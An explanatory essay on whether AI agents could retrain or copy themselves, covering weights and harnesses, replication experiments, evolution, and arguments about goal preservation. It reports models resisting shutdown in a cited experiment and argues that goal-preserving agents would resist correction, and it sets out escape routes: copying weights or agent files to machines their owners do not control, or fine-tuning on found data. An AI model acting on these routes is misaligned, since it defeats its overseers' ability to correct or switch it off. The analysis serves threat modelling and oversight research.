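# AI systems that retrain or copy themselves: the risk, the conditions for it and the oversight it would need

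## What an AI system is made of, and the claim that it could direct its own development

An AI system directs its own development when it changes or copies itself without its developer having decided that it should. Two routes get most of the attention. A system could retrain itself by choosing or making training data and using it to alter the numbers that determine its behaviour. It could also copy itself to a computer that its developer does not control and keep working there. Developers control their systems today largely because they decide what a model learns and can turn it off. A system that retrained itself would take over the choice of what it learns, and its developer could not switch off a copy running on someone else's computer.

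Researchers class both possibilities as "loss of control". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) defines this as AI systems coming to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Whether it could happen depends to a surprising degree on mundane facts, such as where the parts of a system are located and who has permission to change them.

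### Weights, training and running

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network made of many layers of simple processing units, each passing numbers to the next layer. The model's weights are the numbers that record the strength of each connection between units. A training program sets the weights automatically. It feeds the network a stretch of text, compares the network's guess at the next fragment with the one that actually follows, and adjusts the weights to make the guess slightly better. It repeats this over billions or trillions of examples. The first and largest round of training, called pre-training, uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop from scratch.

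Training produces a set of files. A model with 14 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 28 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* that models of that size run on personal computers. The largest model they tested has 123 billion weights.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. The model may learn by imitating examples (supervised fine-tuning) or from a scoring procedure that rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones (reinforcement learning). Both methods cost far less than pre-training. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples taken from a stronger model's output, and the Chinese developer DeepSeek reportedly spent about $10,000 on fine-tuning one of its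 large models. Because of this difference in cost, discussions of self-retraining are nearly always about fine-tuning. An agent could not hide a full pre-training run from its owner, but it might be able to hide a short fine-tuning job on one rented machine.

Running a trained model, which engineers call inference, does not change its weights. A chatbot can seem to remember a correction, but only because the correction is still in the text that the software sends to the model, or in a stored note. To change the weights, a person or a piece of software has to start a separate training run and save the result.

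### From model to agent

A model by itself takes in text and produces text. The software around it, called the harness (or "scaffolding" in many papers), gives it tools, memory and instructions, which turns it into an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes how this works. The harness sends the model a goal, such as "Set up a Bitcoin wallet", and the types of action available. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes the action it selects. The harness reads that text and carries out the action, perhaps by running a command or opening a web page. It then adds the action and its outcome to the prompt and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the agent returns an answer or gets stuck.

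The model produces only text, but when the harness executes that text as a command, the command can move files, rent computers or start a training run. What an agent can do therefore depends as much on its permissions as on its weights.

A medium-sized firm might use an agent in its accounts office to read incoming invoices, draft replies to suppliers and write the monthly report, and give it a command line and access to the firm's shared drive for this work. While looking for a missing receipt, the agent might find a folder of six years of old invoices, each with a senior accountant's corrections. The folder would be close to ideal training data for an agent that handles invoices. Could the agent fine-tune itself on that data?

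### Who can reach the weights

An agent normally cannot open its model's weight file if the firm rents the model from a company such as Anthropic or OpenAI, because the weights are stored on that company's servers. The harness sends text to those servers and receives text back through an application programming interface (API), a channel by which one program makes requests of another. Even a model running on a local computer needs an agent's tools and access to the disk that holds the file. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) states that a language model under normal circumstances "cannot read its own weights". With the tools and disk access, Hintze notes, it could copy the file and start a new instance.

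Copying the harness alone does not solve the problem. An agent built on a remote model can copy all its own software, but the original and the copy still send their requests to the same company's server, and both stop when the company turns that server off. For this reason, Pan and colleagues mainly tested models with downloadable weights.

Fine-tuning services, which some companies sell, are a halfway case. The customer uploads examples and the company trains a private version of the model, but the customer never sees the weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives OpenAI's GPT-5 as an example. An accounts agent that held the firm's login could in principle order such a job and then switch its harness to the new version. It would have retrained itself without reading the weights, but the new version would stay on the company's servers, where the company could delete it.

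A firm that uses an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, can download the files and run them on its own server. Anyone who runs the model can copy it and train it, and so can an agent built on it if the administrator has been careless with permissions. The word "escape" is slightly misleading for open-weight models, because their weights are already public and the developer cannot recall them. A runaway agent would create a working copy, with its harness and instructions, on a machine where its owner had not put it.

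How easily a closed model could reach its own weights depends on where it is deployed. An agent with access to cloud computing infrastructure may have opportunities for self-exfiltration (removing its own weights from its developer's control) that a customer-service chatbot lacks. A closed model is most likely to come within reach of its own weights inside the company that trains it.

### Where the idea came from

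John von Neumann asked in the late 1940s whether a machine could reproduce itself, but the argument that machines would take over their own improvement goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still. Good called the outcome an "intelligence explosion". He was in favour of it, and opened the paper's abstract by declaring that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He wrote that the machine would be the last invention humanity need make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", a condition that people who quote the passage often omit.

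The philosopher David Chalmers later set out the argument in numbered premises in *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010). He argued that, unless there are "defeaters", AI will reach at least human level before long, surpass every human soon after, and far surpass every human soon after that. A defeater is anything that keeps a system from using an ability it has. It may be motivational (the system has too little motivation to use the ability) or situational (for example, a disaster intervenes).

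Recursive self-improvement, the subject of Good's argument, requires machines that are better than people at building AI. An accounts agent that fine-tunes itself on old invoices only has to be competent at a fairly ordinary engineering job. But self-directed development is more demanding in another respect, because the system has to manage without human approval and end up with a successor that still pursues its goals. Good's chain of ever better machines would work just as well if people commissioned and approved every one of them.

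The modern term "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from Kinniment and colleagues, most of them at METR (formerly ARC Evals), an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. A system is capable of it to the extent that it can, without help, make money; turn money or other resources into more computing power; install its weights and harness on new machines and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy is failing and adopt another.

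Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left stealing the weights from the developer off the list. They wanted a threshold that would still be useful after a leak or theft, when the system would not need to break out because its weights would already be available. The definition therefore leaves out one of the main obstacles for a closed model. It also includes abilities, such as earning money, that an agent quietly retraining itself on its owner's server would never need.

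### Six premises

Whether an AI system could direct its own development is too broad a question to test. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) handles the same difficulty with loss of control as a whole by dividing it into eight properties, including autonomous replication and self-preservation, and grading the evidence for each. It does not model how the properties work together. For self-directed development the combination matters a good deal, because one missing piece can be enough to stop it. The full claim, that a system could direct its own development in pursuit of its goals without being stopped, rests on six premises.

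1. The system has a reason to change or copy itself. The reason can be quite innocent: somebody told the accounts agent to bring down its error rate and did not say how. It can also be an instrumental goal, something useful for almost any other goal, as greater skill or a spare copy might be.

2. It can reach its weights and the means to train them. For the accounts agent that means permission to read and replace the model's files, training software, and a machine with enough memory, usually more than the model needs merely to run.

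3. It can find data that improves it. Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, break automated self-improvement into a loop in which a model acquires data, selects the useful part, updates its weights and refines its answers, with automatic evaluation throughout. The corrected invoices would probably help. The rest of the shared drive, with its abandoned drafts and uncorrected mistakes, could make the agent worse, and without a test of some sort it would have no way to tell.

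4. Its goals survive the retraining. Fine-tuning alters the same weights that produce all the rest of the model's behaviour. If the agent comes out better at invoices but pursuing something else, the retraining has not served the goals it started with. The property at stake is goal preservation.

5. It can run where nobody can switch it off. The firm can unplug its own server. It would have a harder time with a copy on a machine rented in another country under a false name.

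6. Nobody notices and stops it in time. A training job keeps chips busy, leaves altered files behind and, on rented machines, turns up on a bill.

Copying requires less than retraining does. The agent needs a reason to copy itself, access to its weights, somewhere to run the copy, and inattentive overseers. Unlike retraining, copying needs no training software or data, and it keeps the agent's goals intact because, in Hintze's words, copying the weights gives "a perfect copy". The advantage of retraining is that the agent can do it where it already is. The firm can unplug the server, but that doesn't stop the agent as long as nobody at the firm knows there is a reason to do so. Once a copy is truly out of reach, people may be unable to do much about it even if they notice it.

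The premises also need different kinds of evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes a system's capabilities, its propensity to use them against human intentions, and the environment in which it runs, including its access and permissions. An experiment in which an agent copies itself on request demonstrates capability, but provides almost no evidence of whether the accounts agent would try the same thing unprompted. Whether the accounts agent could reach its weights at all depends mostly on the firm's administrator.

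Agents have become much better at the technical work. The four that Kinniment and colleagues built in 2023 completed only the easiest of twelve tasks, and one of the hardest was to download a small open-weight model and fine-tune it to handle longer texts. In the study that Hintze published in November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, working as a coding agent, wrote all the code for repeatedly training language models and ran every experiment, while Hintze prompted it, reviewed the code and checked the results.

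## Copying, retraining and evolving are different things

Claude Opus 5.5 ran the experiments for Hintze, who wanted to know whether a language model can reproduce so that its descendants change and adapt over the generations, as living things do. AI systems that copy themselves would not necessarily evolve, because the easiest and most reliable way to copy a model rules evolution out. People who worry about self-copying often assume that the copies would evolve, much as bacteria evolve resistance to antibiotics.

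### What evolution requires

Evolution by natural selection has three requirements. Individuals must reproduce, and their offspring must be able to reproduce too. Individuals must also differ in ways that their offspring inherit. Some of those differences must affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Hintze gives bus timetables as an example that fails the first requirement. Planners improve timetables with genetic algorithms, which are programs that make random variations, keep the best ones and repeat. The timetables vary and the program selects among them, but the timetables don't reproduce.

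One objection is that a language model cannot count as a reproducer because it depends on computers and software it did not make. Hintze answers that no organism would pass such a test. A virus borrows nearly all its machinery from the cell it infects, and viruses certainly evolve. This seems right about evolution, but the dependence still matters a good deal for safety, since whoever controls the host machine can turn it off.

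### A description that the machine uses twice

A machine that builds another machine like itself needs a plan. The new machine needs the plan too, or it could not reproduce. But if the plan has to describe the whole machine, including the plan, it must contain a plan of itself, which contains another, and so on for ever.

Von Neumann avoided the regress by having the machine use one description in two ways. The machine first follows the description as instructions for building the body of its offspring. It then copies the description without interpreting it and puts the copy inside the offspring, so the description never has to include a description of itself. Cells do something similar with DNA, which they read to make proteins and copy when they divide.

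Von Neumann's machine has a part that builds, a part that copies and a part that controls the other two. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* describes what happens if the machine also carries an extra part with another function. A random change to the description of the three core parts can leave the offspring dead or sterile. If the change affects only the extra part, the offspring inherit it and still work. This difference explains much of what Hintze found.

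A language model cannot ordinarily read its own weights, so Hintze gave the models a short description they could recite, called the genome. A controlled software environment runs this text as a program, which builds a new network and trains it on the genome until the network has memorised it. When the environment sends the network the phrase "Let there be life!", the network writes out the genome and the cycle restarts. The network picks each character with some randomness, so it sometimes gets one wrong, and these errors are the mutations. The environment has no network access and models in it cannot read each other's files, so a model cannot copy its parent's weights.

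### Five ways to reproduce a model

Hintze compared five ways a language model could reproduce and tested three of them. Pan and colleagues had already demonstrated copying weight files. To Hintze's knowledge, nobody has tested a lineage that copies its weights, fine-tunes the copy, and inherits and varies the training data.

| Way of reproducing | What the offspring inherits | Where variation comes from | Cost of a copy | Outcome |
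|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the weight file | The exact weights | There is none | Copying a file | Replicates but cannot evolve |
| Retraining from a genome in every generation | The text of the genome | Errors in reciting the genome | Training a small model | Replicates, and selection improves it |
| Copying and mutating the weights | The weights, with random changes | Changes made by a program that the weights produce | Copying a file | Dies out, stops mutating, or improves slightly and stalls |
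| Teaching a child from the parent's output | The genome and part of the parent's knowledge | Errors in reciting the genome | Billions of tokens (fragments of text) and days on a graphics chip | Genome almost exact, much of the knowledge lost |
| Copying the weights and fine-tuning the copy | The weights and a set of training texts | Changes to the training texts | One fine-tuning run | Untested |

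**Copying the weight file.** Suppose a model has spread to a thousand machines, and their owners find and delete half the copies. The remaining copies may have survived because they were on neglected servers, but they have the same weights as the deleted ones, so selection can't make later copies better at hiding. This is only partly reassuring, because a capable model can change its tactics without changing its weights, for example by reading about the deletions and making a note of them.

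**Retraining from a genome.** The simplest genome was 1,791 characters long and built a network of about 1.2 million weights. Hintze followed it for three generations and took 20 offspring genomes in each. Of these, 14, 15 and 14 were exact copies. None of the others was viable, because almost any typing error in a program stops it from working. One failed because its network saved its offspring under a garbled file name that the environment did not look for. Hintze then added comments to the genome, which are lines the computer copies but never executes. A mutation in a comment did no harm, and all 20 of the mutant's offspring inherited it.

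To see whether selection could improve a replicator, Hintze started with one that learned so slowly that only about 5.5% of its offspring were exact copies. Its genome held 48 "genes", lines of simple arithmetic that together set the size of the network and how fast it learned. Damage to a gene would shift a setting a little and leave the program running. A population of 100 such models then competed without being scored, each with the same amount of computing to divide between its own training and producing offspring. Over 16 generations the share of exact copies rose to 92%, although the population nearly died out early on, with only 7 to 12 working models in some generations. Two mutations were responsible for the improvement, and all 88 working models in the last generation had both. Each deleted a line break, which disabled two genes. One mutation made the network wider and the other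 made it learn faster.

That is evolution by any reasonable standard, but only copying improved. In a separate lineage, the genome also carried 100 facts that did not affect how well a model reproduced. After 300 steps, 26 of the lines had mutated, including one about Wimbledon in which "sport" had become "Sporo", and the model could answer 84 of the questions. When Hintze instead selected for a task, catching small falling blocks in a simple game and avoiding large ones, the lineage played perfectly after 107 steps, which took 75 minutes on one graphics chip. Its success depended on a mechanism Hintze had built in to vary the 64 letters controlling the game and leave the rest mostly alone, much like the extra part on von Neumann's machine. Even so, parts of the replicator that selection did not protect decayed, eventually including the mutation mechanism. A goal could decay in the same way.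 A lineage might carry it for many generations, but nothing would keep it intact unless it helped the models reproduce.

**Copying and mutating the weights.** Here the model writes a program that copies its weights and randomly changes some of them, without any training. Hintze ran populations of 100 tiny networks at four mutation rates for up to 5,000 generations. Their average score on the block-catching game rose from 50% to between 57% and 60%, then stopped improving. At the highest mutation rate, most populations died out because harmful changes accumulated faster than selection could remove them.

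Twelve populations at that rate survived because their models had come to write a comment sign in the middle of the line that mutates the weights. The computer ignores whatever follows a comment sign, so the models kept copying themselves but stopped mutating. This unexpected change arose independently in all twelve populations. A model that never mutates has no broken children, so its descendants take over. Hintze then gave a fitness of zero to any child identical to its parent, and all 80 further populations died out.

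Unlike organisms, a language model can reduce its mutation rate to zero, so Hintze suggests that evolution among such replicators may limit itself. The evidence is narrow, because these networks had about 10,000 weights and mutations randomly altered the code for copying as well as the code for playing. Hintze leaves open the possibility that a cleverer scheme would do better.

**Training a child network.** All these replicators contained almost no knowledge. Hintze ran a more realistic test with Qwen3-0.6B, one of the smallest general-purpose language models, with 0.6 billion weights. Its developers had trained it on about 36 trillion tokens, far more than it could output from memory as a genome. So the parent generated a large body of text, and the child, a new network with random weights, learned to match the parent's predictions on it. The child also trained on the genome from time to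 time.

After about a billion tokens of training, most of the genomes the child produced worked, and one from a slightly less trained child trained a grandchild. But the child lost much of its parent's knowledge. Hintze measured how much of the parent's margin over guessing the child kept on seven standard tests. (If guessing scores 25%, the parent 55% and the child 35%, the child has kept a third.) The child had kept about a third after 2 billion tokens, which took about two days on one H200, a data-centre chip that costs $100 to $200 to rent for that long. It best retained the facts its parent was most confident about. Hintze's best-fitting curve levels off at about 0.41 of the margin however long training continues, but a straight line fits the data equally well, so the ceiling is not yet known. The loss was expected, because earlier work had shown that models trained on other models'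 output lose what is rare in it.

Training time is the other obstacle. Hintze estimates that training one child on 10 billion tokens would take 10 to 16 days, and training a population of 100 would take four and a half years on one high-end gaming card.

### Why the claim needs a copy that the system then fine-tunes

A system that directs its own development must change in a way it has chosen and remain competent enough to do so again. An exact copy is competent but unchanged. Random changes to a copy's weights mostly damage it, and a child that starts from random weights lacks much of its parent's ability. Fine-tuning a copy avoids these problems because the copy starts with everything the parent has learned, and fine-tuning changes only some of it. If the result is worse, the parent still exists and can fine-tune another copy on different data.

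It also avoids a mismatch that Hintze found between the ability needed to be a replicator and the ability needed to write one. A network with a few tens of thousands of weights can memorise and recite a genome, but whoever writes the genome has to produce a working program that trains a network to recite that same program. Claude Opus 5.5 had written the genomes for the main experiments. When Hintze asked other models to write one from a description of the rules, five of nine leading models succeeded, as did two of seven open-weight models with 14 to 32 billion weights. None of the 18 models Hintze ran on local computers succeeded. The smallest model to succeed had 27 billion weights, 45 times as many as Qwen3-0.6B, which already took a lot of resources to rebuild by teaching.

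The models cheap enough to rebuild could therefore recite the training program needed to replicate themselves but not write it, while the models that could write it would cost far too much to rebuild. The boundary between the two groups is rough. Most of the larger models had only one conversation to succeed in, and the local ones ran with their weights stored at reduced precision, which can make a model worse. Size also doesn't fully explain the results, because other models of about 30 billion weights failed. The gap is still wide, but it doesn't limit a model that copies its own weights. Such a model can write the training program, copy the weights file and fine-tune the copy.

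Hintze did not test this and knew of no system that inherits, varies and selects the training texts for its own fine-tuning. Such a system would be an evolving lineage, but self-directed development requires much less. The accounts agent would count as developing itself if it fine-tuned one copy of itself on the old invoices and switched to that copy, even if the new version never did the same.

Hintze's name for the process is "Lamarckian self-modification", after the naturalist Jean-Baptiste Lamarck, who held that animals pass on traits they acquire during their lives. Biology mostly does not work like that, but a model that fine-tunes itself and then copies the result would. Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, give a mathematical account of how much difference it makes. In their model the environment is in one of two states in each generation, the first with probability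 *p*. Each individual bets on the first state with probability *f*, and only those who bet correctly reproduce. A population grows fastest over the long run when *f* equals *p*. Otherwise it loses this much growth in each generation:

*R* = *p* log(*p*/*f*) + (1 − *p*) log((1 − *p*)/(1 − *f*))

If the first state comes up 80% of the time and individuals bet on it only half the time, *R* is about 0.19, which means their numbers grow by a factor about 18% smaller in a typical generation. Under Darwinian evolution, *f* is fixed at birth, so the population improves only as better bettors replace worse ones, which can take arbitrarily long if good bettors are rare at the start. Under Lamarckian evolution, individuals learn, move *f* towards *p* and pass on the new value. Lo and Zhao add an even faster process, "agent-directed" evolution, in which an individual makes several variants of itself,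 tests them and keeps the best.

The ranking is not very surprising, since each process adds something useful to the one before. The result about mistakes is more interesting. Suppose the test an agent uses to compare its variants wrongly rewards betting on the first state half the time. The agent then reaches 50% sooner if it tries more variants, and its measured performance keeps improving while the 18% loss remains. Natural selection can eventually correct this because it acts on what actually happens, but possibly very slowly. An agent that judged its retraining by how few drafts the accountants sent back would have the same problem if the accountants had stopped reading them.

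### Who does the selecting

Whether any of this would amount to dangerous evolution depends partly on whether people decide which versions survive. *Evolvable AI*, by Müller, Steels and Szathmáry, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without anyone choosing it. Present systems mostly fit the breeder scenario, even where AI does much of the design. *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) models a case in between, in which programs design their own descendants and people decide which programs get computing power.

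The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, accepts the distinction and thinks it should reassure people for now. Boudry argues that breeding and blind selection both satisfy the minimal definition of natural selection, but only blind selection tends to produce selfish creatures. AI developers, he says, breed for obedience, much as farmers bred docile cattle. He quotes an objection from Müller and colleagues that farmers never selected cattle for intelligence, whereas developers do select AI for cognitive ability, which is what lets people stay in control of animals. Boudry replies that chess programs have surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. The comparison is weak because a chess program, unlike an agent with a command line, cannot act outside the game.

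They disagree less about what would happen if AI systems began to reproduce without supervision. Boudry expects that they would be very hard to eradicate, since each attempt would leave behind the ones best at evading it. But he also expects an arms race like the one with computer viruses, which has gone on for decades without catastrophe. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, agree that the self-copying that AI systems have shown so far did not come about through evolution, but argue that such copying opens the way to the ecosystem scenario. Hintze's results suggest that unsupervised copying would not be enough, because exact copies of a weight file have no inherited differences and would not begin to evolve until they acquired some. They could acquire them from fine-tuning or, much more easily, from the text files that an agent keeps.

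### Which self does the agent copy?

An agent has weights, a harness with instructions and memory files, and goals, at least in the sense that its behaviour is directed at some outcome. Any of these could be the "self" in "copies itself". We seldom have to ask which one is the self in people, because they stay together, but in AI systems they can easily be separated, and the answer affects whether a particular event counts as copying.

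Weights are the obvious candidate for an AI system's self, because they are files that people can count and compare. If the weights are the self, one self may be in many conversations at once, since a popular model may be running in all of them. The accounts agent and an agent working for one of the firm's suppliers might run on the same model and argue over the same invoice, and the same self would then be on both sides. Ending a conversation also wouldn't shut anything down, since the same weights would still be running elsewhere.

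The harness and its files are better for telling the two agents apart, because the agents have different instructions and memories. Identifying an agent by its weights works least well when the agent copies its files while renting someone else's model. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source harness that became popular early in 2026, would need to copy only a small set of text files holding its instructions, character and notes, about 50 kilobytes in all. The weights of a large model can take up a terabyte, some 20 million times as much. These text files are what distinguish one OpenClaw agent from another, and anyone can download the rest of the harness for free. An agent that put its files on another server and started the harness there would have reproduced without copying any weights. Such an agent is usually called a "personality self-replicator".

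Personality self-replicators could meet all three requirements for evolution. They reproduce, they edit their own files and pass the edits on, and some edits would presumably lead to more copies than others. Their mutations would also do much less damage than those in Hintze's genomes, because one wrong character usually breaks a program, but a language model can follow an instruction with a spelling mistake in it. The changes would not have to be random either. An agent could write down what had worked and give the note to its copies, which would make its line Lamarckian from the start. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) therefore proposes a risk assessment that examines the system around a model as well as the model.

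Such an agent is vulnerable because it depends on a company to run its model. Somebody must pay for the model, and the company can close the account. The agent could move its files intact to another company's model, but much of its behaviour would change. Training shapes a model's character and limits as well as its skills, so an agent with the same instructions and memories may act quite differently on a different model. Running an open-weight model on its own machine would end its dependence on the company, but it would need enough memory and chips to do so.

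*How to Count AIs* (Arbel, Goldstein and Salib, 2026) counts as one agent any collection of models, instances and memories that acts to bring about a coherent set of goals. It uses goals because it is concerned with legal liability, and a penalty deters an agent only if it falls on whatever is pursuing the goal. This definition works well for an agent whose parts change one at a time. If the accounts agent gets new weights in March, new instructions in June and a new memory file in September, none of its original parts remain, but it may still be pursuing the same goals. But nobody can look up an agent's goals in a file. Two agents may behave alike while pursuing different goals, and the difference might show only when it is too late to be useful.

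A goal can also refer to the agent that has it, and Arbel and colleagues call such goals "indexical". If the accounts agent aims for the invoices to be right, a copy that gets them right is as good as the original. But if it aims to be the one that gets them right, a copy on another server is a competitor for its job. Agents with these two goals could have the same weights and nearly the same instructions, and might behave identically until a copy appeared. Arbel and colleagues therefore doubt that a model whose weights reached the internet would necessarily have "escaped". The agent that sent the weights there might have done nothing to advance its own goals.

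An experiment by Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, has been cited as a sign that some models' concern for their own survival extends to their copies. Models that already resisted being turned off resisted more when their instructions said that the machine held their only copy. The evidence is thin because the same sentence also said that they would never run again, which alone might explain the change.

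Other writers doubt that there must be a single answer. *Functional Selves and AI Welfare* (2026) distinguishes what kind of self a system has from how many there are, so two systems can have the same functional self and still be two. *Eigenism* (2026) treats survival as a matter of degree. It argues that a rational AI would welcome an upgrade to its abilities but would regard losing its memories or character as being destroyed and then replaced. On this account, the accounts agent would survive fine-tuning on old invoices, provided the training changed its skill with invoices and left its character alone. The argument is about what such a system would have reason to care about, and is not evidence that any existing model cares.

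## Would a goal-directed system want to change itself?

A single training run can change both an agent's skills and its character, so retraining poses a problem for an agent that would accept better skills but not a different character. Theorists have argued since 2007 about how such a system would choose. They use "wants" and "fears" only as shorthand when they write about AI systems. In this sense, a system wants something if it acts like a planner pursuing that thing, whether or not it has feelings.

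### Why more ability serves almost any goal

Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that we could predict a good deal about an advanced AI system's behaviour even if we knew only that it had a goal. Whatever the goal is, the system will probably make more progress towards it if it is more capable, has more resources and keeps running. Omohundro called the tendencies to seek these advantages "drives", and expected them in any sufficiently advanced system unless its designers took specific steps against them.

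*AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), the transcript of a conference talk on the paper, describes a robot whose only goal is to play chess. A faster algorithm or a better way of learning would help the robot in every later game, so it has a strong reason to improve its own software. Omohundro doubted that designers could simply forbid this. If they blocked the robot's access to its code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it an aversion to altering itself, it might build another program to do the computation it could not do itself.

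In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) turned the idea into a general thesis called instrumental convergence. Some intermediate goals raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list includes self-preservation, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Most people file a tax return every year, but we wouldn't normally say they have a drive to do it. Similarly, if the accounts agent retrained itself, the most likely reason would be that a training run looked like a sensible way to make fewer mistakes with invoices.

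Bostrom's version also has qualifications that later retellings often omit. Intelligence uses time, storage and processing, and an agent with reliable expert advice may not need much of its own. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. Similarly, an accounts agent that can ask a senior accountant about every odd invoice gains little from learning to judge them itself. Bostrom thought the case for self-improvement was overwhelming only for an agent with more or less unlimited goals and a chance of becoming the first superintelligence. *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the broader claim that AIs able to improve themselves probably will, because greater intelligence helps with almost anything.

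### The same reasoning protects the goals

Omohundro and Bostrom also conclude that a system will protect its present goals. If the chess robot came to prefer draughts, it would play less chess. The later robot might be content, but the present robot decides whether to make the change, and by its standards the change would be a disaster. Omohundro gives the example of an agent that loves books until somebody tampers with it and it starts burning them.

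Self-improvement is therefore both very useful and very dangerous, so Omohundro expected systems to study themselves closely and deliberate before making any change. He also expected them to work out exactly what their goals were and store them explicitly as a utility function, a rule that gives every possible outcome a score. The robot could then rewrite its chess algorithms any number of times without changing the scores.

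A language model's skills and its goals, so far as it has any, are in the same weights, so neither its owner nor the model itself can improve the skills separately from the goals. This makes the conflict between improving a system and protecting its goals considerably sharper for current systems than for the ones Omohundro had in mind.

Both writers think a system might change its goals in some circumstances. An agent might adopt a desire for revenge, and let others see this, because the threat would deter them from attacking. It might delete part of a very large utility function to save space. Bostrom adds that an agent could have a goal about its own goals, such as becoming compassionate. People do something similar when they decide to have a child, knowing they will come to value the child in a way they do not yet.

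### When a rational agent changes its goals

Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, worked out mathematically when the argument for goal protection holds. In their model, an agent acts on the world at every step and can also choose the utility function, or the policy (the rule for selecting actions), that it will use from the next step on. Utility at each step lies between 0 and 1. The agent discounts later steps by a factor γ, which is less than 1, and tries to maximise the expected value of this sum:

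*u*(now) + γ *u*(next step) + γ² *u*(the step after) + …

Whether a goal-directed agent would want to change itself depends on whether it scores later steps by its present goals or by the goals it will have by then. It also depends on whether it realises that, if it changes its policy, the new policy will choose its later actions.

| Type of agent | Scores the future by | Expects its later actions to come from | What it does |
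|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The goals it will have then | Either policy (the result is the same) | Gives itself goals that any outcome satisfies |
| Ignorant | Its present goals | Its present policy, even after a change | Has no preference about changing itself, so it may do so by accident |
| Realistic | Its present goals | The changed policy | Makes only changes that do no harm by its present goals |

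Everitt and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that plays chess by typing its moves. A bug in the program lets it type a command that sets its utility to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent types the command, because its sum then becomes 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), which is the highest total possible. The ignorant agent assigns the same value to typing it and not typing it. The realistic agent does not type it, because its later self would then have no reason to win at chess.

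They proved that if the realistic agent starts with the best possible policy for its original goals, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good for those goals. A later policy may choose badly in situations that will never arise, but that does no harm. The designers don't have to penalise self-modification to get this result, so the agent remains free to make useful changes such as speeding up its code. The proof doesn't rule out other kinds of cheating, such as altering the chess program so that it reports a win.

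An intelligent agent therefore does not automatically protect its goals. To do so, it has to foresee how a change will affect its later behaviour and judge that behaviour by its current goals. An agent that does both will also resist its designers if they gave it the wrong goals and want to correct them.

The theorem is of limited help with self-retraining because its agent already has the best possible policy, so it cannot get better at achieving its goals, and it knows exactly what every modification will do. An agent deciding whether to fine-tune itself has a lot to gain and doesn't know what it will become. Everitt and colleagues named full knowledge as the next assumption to relax. Ten years later, the survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) still treats the formal results as conditional claims about idealised agents. It lists as an open question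 whether goals and constraints persist when systems built on language models revise themselves many times.

An accounts agent built today would perhaps most resemble the ignorant type. It might start a fine-tuning job to lower the error rate, just as it would run any other command, without considering that the job would change how it makes decisions. It could therefore retrain itself without weighing any of the arguments in this section.

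### When the gamble pays

For an agent that does weigh them, the choice is a gamble, and a small example with invented figures shows what it depends on. Suppose the accounts agent wants the invoices to be right and expects a score of 0.4 if it stays as it is. Retraining would raise the score to 0.8 if its goals survive. If they don't, the successor will pursue something else and the invoices will score 0. Let *p* be the chance that the goals survive. Retraining is then worth 0.8*p*, and it beats staying put if

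0.8*p* > 0.4, that is, if *p* > 0.5.

A successor with different goals could also do damage. It might use the agent's permissions for its own purposes and leave the accounts in a worse state than if nobody had touched them. If that counts as −0.4, retraining pays only if

0.8*p* − 0.4(1 − *p*) > 0.4, that is, if *p* > 0.67.

In general, let *N* be the score without retraining, *G* the score if the goals survive retraining and *B* the score if they do not. The agent should retrain if *p*, the probability that the goals survive, is greater than (*N* − *B*)/(*G* − *B*). Rational agents with the same goal can therefore make opposite choices if they have different beliefs about training. Most arguments about self-improvement concern one of these four quantities, so the formula also helps to identify where people disagree.

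### Salib's argument that an improved system threatens its original

Peter Salib's *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024) states the opposing view most fully. Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, accepts the standard reasons to think a highly capable AI would endanger people: it could have almost any goal, it would have instrumental reasons to seek power, and nobody knows how to align it reliably with its makers' wishes. He then points out that an AI about to create a more capable AI is in the same position as its own makers. In the formula, he thinks *p* is low and *B* is terrible.

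The simplest case has two separate agents. An AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel, and the steel collector starts dismantling the hardware its maker runs on. Giving the new system the same goal may not help. If each gets credit only for the paper clips it makes itself, the two are competitors, and the newer one is stronger.

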